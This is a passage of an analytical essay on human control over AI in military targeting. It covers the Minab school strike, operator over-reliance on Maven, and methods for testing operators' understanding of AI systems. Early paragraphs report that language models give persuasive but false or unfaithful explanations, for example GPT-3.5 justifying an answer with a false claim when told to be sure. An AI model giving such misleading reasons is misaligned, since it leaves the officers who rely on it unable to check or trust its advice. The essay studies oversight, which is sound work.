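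For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues completely separated choosing an answer from explaining it. They took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, and only then prompted the model to explain that answer. They could also get explanations with any degree of confidence they asked for. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. Told to be sure, it explained that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is false, and it gave reasons to doubt the same answer when told to be unsure.

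Many newer models generate written reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced it. For example, the reasoning might attribute a building's rank to its position on the harbour when the rank depended mostly on the word "naval" in an old record.

A stated reason can still help if an officer can check it, as with the enlarged picture of the vehicle's roof. If the reason is "Recent imagery shows military vehicles", the officer can look up a dated image, but "high strategic importance" can't be checked this way.

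Few experiments have tested how officers or analysts handle this kind of advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, and other studies looked at West Point cadets and drone operators, but none of this work shows how often a working staff would catch a well-written recommendation based on an old record.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier put it at 168 or more.

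The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. People later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

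The most specific claim about AI comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. They said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

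Both accounts could be true, because the software could have worked exactly as Palantir built it while the staff relied on it for a check it didn't perform. If the officials are right, the staff had a wrong mental model of the software and took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, much as *Gettysburg*'s crew took the lack of an IFF response as a sign that a track was hostile. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all. Staff will need to know what the new tools check, or they could make the same mistake about something else the tools don't check.

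An officer who knew that Maven wasn't checking the age of its data might have prevented the strike by looking at one recent photograph. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The school also had a website. Checking this one building would have been quick, but the staff had hundreds of others to consider. The officials cited by Bloomberg also blamed cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the order to open with an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets.

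The same error could have happened without AI. In Syria in the mid-2010s, the US military sometimes used target data that was 10 or 20 years old. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame for Minab because people had maintained the faulty data. Their account fairly describes how the record came to be wrong, but it doesn't explain why nobody caught the error afterwards. Reliance on software may have contributed to that failure.

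Much of the evidence that would settle the question isn't public. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. It also reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the inquiry would not be made public until after 3 November at the earliest.

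Without that report, outsiders can't tell what the approving officer's screen showed, how long the officer had, or whether Claude ranked the site or drafted a justification for striking it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site. Even if that is correct, the software may have found the target itself or only passed on an entry from an existing list. Retired general David Petraeus offered the opinion that a human made the final decision. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency, quotes a senator who saw no reason to think AI had any part in targeting during the war, though she wanted to know for certain. Her view conflicts with what the officials in Bloomberg's report described.

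In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding concerns the responsibility of the United States and doesn't establish what the software contributed.

### Human approval and the case for speed

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

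When the military describes its safeguards in public, it relies largely on that approval. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helps his staff get through huge amounts of information, while people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on the use of AI in the steps leading up to them.

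Hegseth and the witnesses can both be right, because a person can approve every strike and still control very little if that person sees only an old record with a persuasive argument attached. The crew that shot down the Tornado had probably approved the engagement too. To show that approval amounts to control, the military would have to say what its officers can check, how long they have, and how often they reject a recommendation. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking.

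Minab also doesn't yet prove the witnesses' claim that AI made approval meaningless, because nobody outside the inquiry knows what the approving officer did. Going back to eight or nine separate systems would not by itself have brought the 2019 note to anyone's attention. For this reason, some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and sends anything odd to a person.

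Those who argue for faster decisions point to the speed of the enemy. Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports a September 2026 panel on defence against drones, where Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, said that drones come in masses and leave an operator seconds to respond. He wants people to start inside the loop and eventually move outside it. His company would benefit from that, but the time limit is real, and a base that waits for a person to approve each shot could be overwhelmed.

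The argument is much weaker for a building that has been in the same place for decades. The urgency came from the plan to hit many targets at once, and nothing about the school in Minab itself required a decision within seconds. Commanders can have good reasons for such a plan, because an enemy who survives the first day will move and fire his missiles. But they choose when the attack begins, so staffs can check fixed sites beforehand.

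The US military already has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

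## Testing whether operators understand the system

If the officials who described the Minab inquiry to Bloomberg are right, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Asking them beforehand "What will the software do with a building that nobody has checked since 2013?" might have exposed the mistake in a minute. Asking whether they trusted Maven would not have, because they could have rated it six out of seven for combining maps and video quickly, without thinking about old records.

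A trust rating also can only be judged against how well the system performs in particular conditions. If the soldier with the drone feed rates trust in the recogniser at five out of seven, that may be too high in forest and too low in the open. Even a well-calibrated rating doesn't measure how much the soldier actually relies on the recogniser.

### Measuring what operators know

The most direct way to test an operator's mental model is to show them new cases and ask them to predict what the system will output, or whether it will be right, before revealing the answer.

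A soldier who knows nothing about the hypothetical recogniser can score 84.5% by predicting that every output is right, because the recogniser is right in 84.5% of cases. Testers can avoid this by using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. On 20 such cases, someone who guesses will get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The test also has to include cases unlike those the operator has already seen, because ten more yellow school buses would not reveal a mistaken belief about what the software recognises.

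Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a situation that would make a good test question. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Pentagon policy is unclear on whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one. Whatever the policy allows, a commander who can't predict whether the swarm would do this doesn't understand it well enough to launch it.

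A good score on a prediction test shows that operators can predict the system's behaviour when they have time to think and nothing else to do. They may still fail to use that knowledge under pressure. They may also be right for the wrong reason, so testers should ask them to explain their predictions.

Written tests on a system's limits are quicker. Before 2003, asking Patriot's users whether the system could classify an aircraft as a missile would have exposed their most dangerous belief. But a written test covers only the limits that testers know about and pass on, and it can't show whether people will remember the answer when they need it. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready might well have correctly explained on a test what that order does in automatic mode. People who do well on questions about how a system works also may not use it well, since those who best understood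 the cover-letter assistant made more errors with it.

Testers often measure situation awareness with a method that Endsley developed. They pause a simulation at a moment the operators can't predict, blank the screens, and ask what is happening and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The useful question would have been "Is IFF working now?" on the *Gettysburg* and "Is that aircraft climbing or descending?" on the *Vincennes*.

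These probes partly test memory. An operator who has forgotten an aircraft's altitude but can find it in a second will do badly, even though forgetting it may not matter in practice. Testers can instead leave the screens on and time the answers. Either way, repeated questions teach operators what to watch, so a crew that has answered the IFF question twice will probably check IFF more often than it would at sea. Testers also can't pause a real battle to ask questions.

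### Measuring trust, workload and reliance

Trust scales are still useful for tracking changes in trust. A common one, from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. If ratings fall after an update that improved the system, instructors have a warning of disuse before anyone switches the system off. However, the scale's statements are about the system as a whole, so it misses what Lee and See call specificity unless testers ask about each function separately.

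The usual workload scale is NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The ratings can help explain a crew's mistakes. If operators accept the system's wrong labels only when their workload is high, more training on where the system fails probably won't help. But people fill in the scale afterwards from memory, and one rating for a whole shift may hide a short peak in workload, which is a serious weakness in air defence.

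The best evidence of reliance is a record of what operators did with each output, if testers interpret it carefully. Suppose a soldier accepts 90 of 100 labels but would have given the same label unaided in 80 of the 100 cases. Only the other 20 cases show whether the soldier relies on the software. The soldier followed it in ten of them, so the rate of reliance is 50%, not 90%. Testers can't calculate this rate unless they record the soldier's own judgement before showing the label. They also need to know the right answer in each case, which a simulation can supply.

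Such records don't show why operators acted as they did, but interviews can reveal some of the reasons. Interviews are also the only measure here that can easily uncover a belief no tester thought to ask about. The Patriot soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed, for example, explained that they had taught themselves much of what they knew. But people can't report a bias they haven't noticed, and they often construct a reason after the event. Telling them the right answer before the interview makes this worse. In a group interview, a private might not contradict a sergeant.

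Each measure leaves open questions that another can answer, and the combination often points to a remedy:

| Pattern in the results | Likely problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts failures badly and accepts wrong outputs | Doesn't know where the system fails | Practice on those failures |
| Predicts failures well but accepts wrong outputs when busy | Has no time to use that knowledge | Fewer tasks, or a second person |
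| Passes the written test but doesn't know the current mode | Poor display or poor handover between watches | A clearer display, or a rule for reporting faults |
| Predicts successes well but rejects right outputs | Fears blame, or dislikes the system for another reason | Interviews, then perhaps a change in the unit's rules |

A tester who measured only reliance could not tell the first pattern from the second, and might recommend training for operators who need another person working with them.

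### Two crews with almost the same score

Two crews can get the same final score but have opposite problems. Suppose they each judge the same 100 outputs from an AI that is right in 80 cases. A crew always finds the correct answer after rejecting a wrong output, and always makes an error by rejecting a right one.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Right outputs rejected | 4 | 16 |
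| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs rejected and corrected | 6 | 16 |
| **Final score** | **82** | **80** |

Crew A scores slightly higher, but it accepts 70% of the wrong outputs, so it tends towards misuse. Crew B accepts only 20% of the wrong outputs but also rejects 20% of the right ones, so it tends towards disuse. Crew B would have got the same score of 80 by accepting every output.

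Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues used to judge displays, separates two things that the final score mixes together. One is how well a crew can tell right outputs from wrong ones, measured by *d'* ("d-prime"):

*d'* = *z*(share of right outputs accepted) − *z*(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. For crew A, *d'* is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. For crew B, it is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. A crew that accepted right and wrong outputs equally often would have a *d'* of zero.

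The other quantity is general willingness to accept, whatever the output. The usual measure is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right outputs accepted) + *z*(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. Crew A's *c* is about −1.1 and crew B's is 0. Crew B is thus better at spotting errors but too reluctant to accept, given that four outputs in five are right.

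The crews need different training. If crew B kept its *d'* and simply accepted more, it could reach about 86, by accepting roughly 76 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. Crew A can gain almost nothing by changing its willingness, because 82 is already about the best score possible with a *d'* of 1.1. If an instructor warned crew A about automation bias until it was as cautious as crew B, without teaching it where the AI fails, its score would drop to about 71. (These figures assume the bell-curve model behind *d'*, which real crews will fit only roughly.)

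Which crew is better now depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Crew A accepts 10 more wrong outputs than crew B, and crew B rejects 12 more right ones than crew A. Crew B is therefore better if accepting a wrong output is more than 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is usually the case when a wrong output could lead the crew to fire at a friendly aircraft.

The scores also depend on the assumption that crews can correct whatever they rightly reject. If they managed this only half the time, crew A would score 79 and crew B 72, and both would do worse than the AI alone.

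The difference in the crews' willingness to accept the AI's outputs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in *d'* could easily be, because the test included only 20 wrong outputs. Each crew would have to judge about 330 cases for a difference in *d'* of this size to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a tester would have to show 2,000 cases to get 20 wrong outputs. The tester could plant some errors instead, but that can make operators too suspicious, as it can in training.

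### The Pentagon's guidance on testing people with AI

The US Army tested Patriot mainly as a machine. Hawley writes that its designers and testers paid little explicit attention to which tasks would be left to the operators, or whether operators could reasonably be expected to do them. They also neglected how reliable the decisions made jointly by the hardware and its crew would be.

In 2024 the Pentagon issued guidance on testing human systems integration for AI. It lists 13 concepts for testers to consider, from the quality of the information an operator gets to the operator's mental model of the system. The guidance is advice on what to include in a test strategy, so a programme still has to choose which concepts matter for its operators and how to measure them.

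The guidance recommends testing with representative users. Test teams are often tempted to use a "golden crew", a hand-picked group with more skill or experience than the soldiers who will get the system. Suppose that, unaided, a golden crew is right about 90% of vehicles in forest and an ordinary crew about 70%. Both know the recogniser's limits perfectly and rely on it only in the open. The golden crew will reach 93.5% overall and the ordinary crew 87.5%. A commander who read only the golden crew's test report would expect 93.5% from ordinary crews, even though the crew in the test understood the system perfectly.

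Representative users need representative training as well, which the crews in the 2006 test of Patriot's new software lacked.

The Pentagon also acknowledges in the guidance that existing scales for mental models suit military testing poorly, which leaves testers without a standard instrument for what they most need to measure. A workload scale needs few changes to go from a tank to a submarine, but a test of whether soldiers know that a recogniser fails under netting is useless for a system that fails in snow. Somebody therefore has to write new questions for each system, and perhaps for each version, which makes it hard to compare results between programmes.

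The guidance also supports testing after fielding. Operators keep learning once they have the system, and what they learn may be wrong. A unit may also move to different terrain, receive an update, or lose the people who attended the original course, so an earlier pass may no longer show that its current operators understand the system.

Later documents cover testing more generally. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI covers tests during development. The department's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024, covers a later stage, when testers judge whether a unit can fight with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual has more force than the guidance or the guidebook because it assigns responsibilities and sets procedures.

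### What the rules require

The main American rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must enable operators and commanders to understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

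A programme could test each of these requirements. For the first, it could ask trained operators to predict what the weapon will do next. For the second, it could pause a simulation and ask them about the system's status. For the training requirement, it could give them a written test on the system's limits, followed by an exercise in which the system reaches those limits.

The directive's best-known requirement is harder to test. Weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security points out that this standard has no agreed definition. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on the situation. This is reasonable for a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts tanks. But testers can't pass or fail a crew until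 somebody specifies what the crew must be able to notice and stop, and how quickly.

The directive may also not cover the software in the previous section. It governs weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action would fit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Under the current wording, the Pentagon could require a drone operator to understand the drone's interface without requiring the same of a staff officer who approves targets in Maven.

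The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon's update to its autonomous weapons directive would prevent friendly fire by those weapons, and questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the effects of any changes (Gallego, 2026). An annual review could help by giving the Pentagon a regular occasion to add to the directive what units have learned about operators. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the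 directive to specific weapons, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a review helps.

A separate Pentagon instruction on human systems integration (HSI), 5000.95 of April 2022, applies to equipment of all kinds. It makes programme managers responsible for planning HSI early and carrying it through development. This includes the operator in a project's plans and budget, but a programme could follow the instruction without ever asking anyone to predict an AI's errors.

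British rules cover AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so a British targeting staff would have less reason to wonder whether the rules applied to its software. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which turns the ethical principles of its 2022 policy into directions for projects. One of those principles is understanding. JSP 936 also makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for AI there.

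None of these British or American rules sets a pass mark for understanding, and that affects who takes the blame. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That rule is defensible because software can't answer to a court, but it is much fairer to operators who have shown in a test that they can predict the tool's failures than to those who have only attended a briefing.

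### Whether anyone has the staff to do it

These tests require people who understand both statistics and how soldiers work, and the Pentagon was short of them before the latest expansion of AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed human systems integration and the AI testing workforce among the Air Force's shortcomings. DefenseScoop reported that Jon Elliott, test chief of the Pentagon's central AI office, warned when the office was new that the department would have trouble finding enough qualified testers.

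In a memorandum of May 2025, Hegseth reduced the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the 2024 manual, to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that this would remove duplicated work, and the services still have their own test organisations. But the central office checks those organisations' conclusions, and it now has far fewer staff to find out who the test crews were and how they had trained.

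KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a more recent survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. In October, the office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, so the 2024 guidance's case for testing after fielding has apparently not reached everyone.

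The auditors also looked at the division that helps teach the department's principles for responsible AI. In 2023 it had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. These staffing figures are only indirect evidence about testing, because the division's job is education and oversight. The ten projects are also a small sample, and some are at an early stage. Officials did say that more access to people with the division's expertise would help them.

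The shortage of specialists matters most for measures that need skilled judgement. A programme with no specialist can still hand out a trust scale and average the answers, but it will find it harder to write a prediction test for a new recogniser, plant realistic errors in a simulation, or notice that a crew with a score of 82% accepts nearly everything the system reports. Programmes short of specialists are therefore likely to measure operators' trust but not their understanding.

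### The case against more testing

Commanders who urgently need equipment have a strong objection to such testing. Suppose a new defence against drones would stop four more attacks a month than the old one. Delaying it for three months to study whether crews understand it would let 12 more attacks through, and some of those could kill people. Soldiers also can't learn much about a system while it is in storage.

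Hegseth has made this argument official policy for counter-drone equipment. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim or conditional approval while the longer paperwork continues. They must also reuse another service's test results where these fit.

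Under the same memorandum, however, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely and the training is in place. Checking that they can requires testing them. A basic prediction test with 40 images, at 20 seconds each, takes under 15 minutes. Collecting the images and establishing the right answers takes longer, but developers need both to test the software anyway. If all this delayed the drone defence by a day, the expected harm would be about an eighth of an attack, rather than 12 attacks.

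Interim approval works well with this kind of testing. A unit could receive the system at once, with permission to use it only where no friendly aircraft fly, and gain wider permission when its crews passed. Reusing another service's results is riskier. Evidence that the radar detects small drones should hold for any unit with the same radar and surroundings, but test results on whether operators understand its warnings apply only to the operators tested. Less experienced crews took over Patriot's automatic mode after 1991, and an approval based on tests of the earlier crews would not have shown whether the new ones understood it.

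In an October letter, two leaders of Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, promised to expand systems based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", because commanders must be able to use them in combat. That is a better standard than a completed checklist, and exercises could give testers the records they need of how operators rely on the systems.

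The Army's experience with Patriot after 1991 showed that combat is a poor way to find out what operators believe about a system. An operator who accepts every output will have an excellent record until the system is wrong.

The Pentagon's newer software rules offer a way to keep testing fast as systems change. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes an instruction that connects operational evaluation with the automated pipelines that build and deliver software. Before each release, such a pipeline could run the old and new versions of an image recogniser on the same thousand images and flag those where their outputs differ. Testers could then ask a few ordinary crews to predict the new version's output on 20 of the flagged images, and withhold the update only from crews who still expected the old output.
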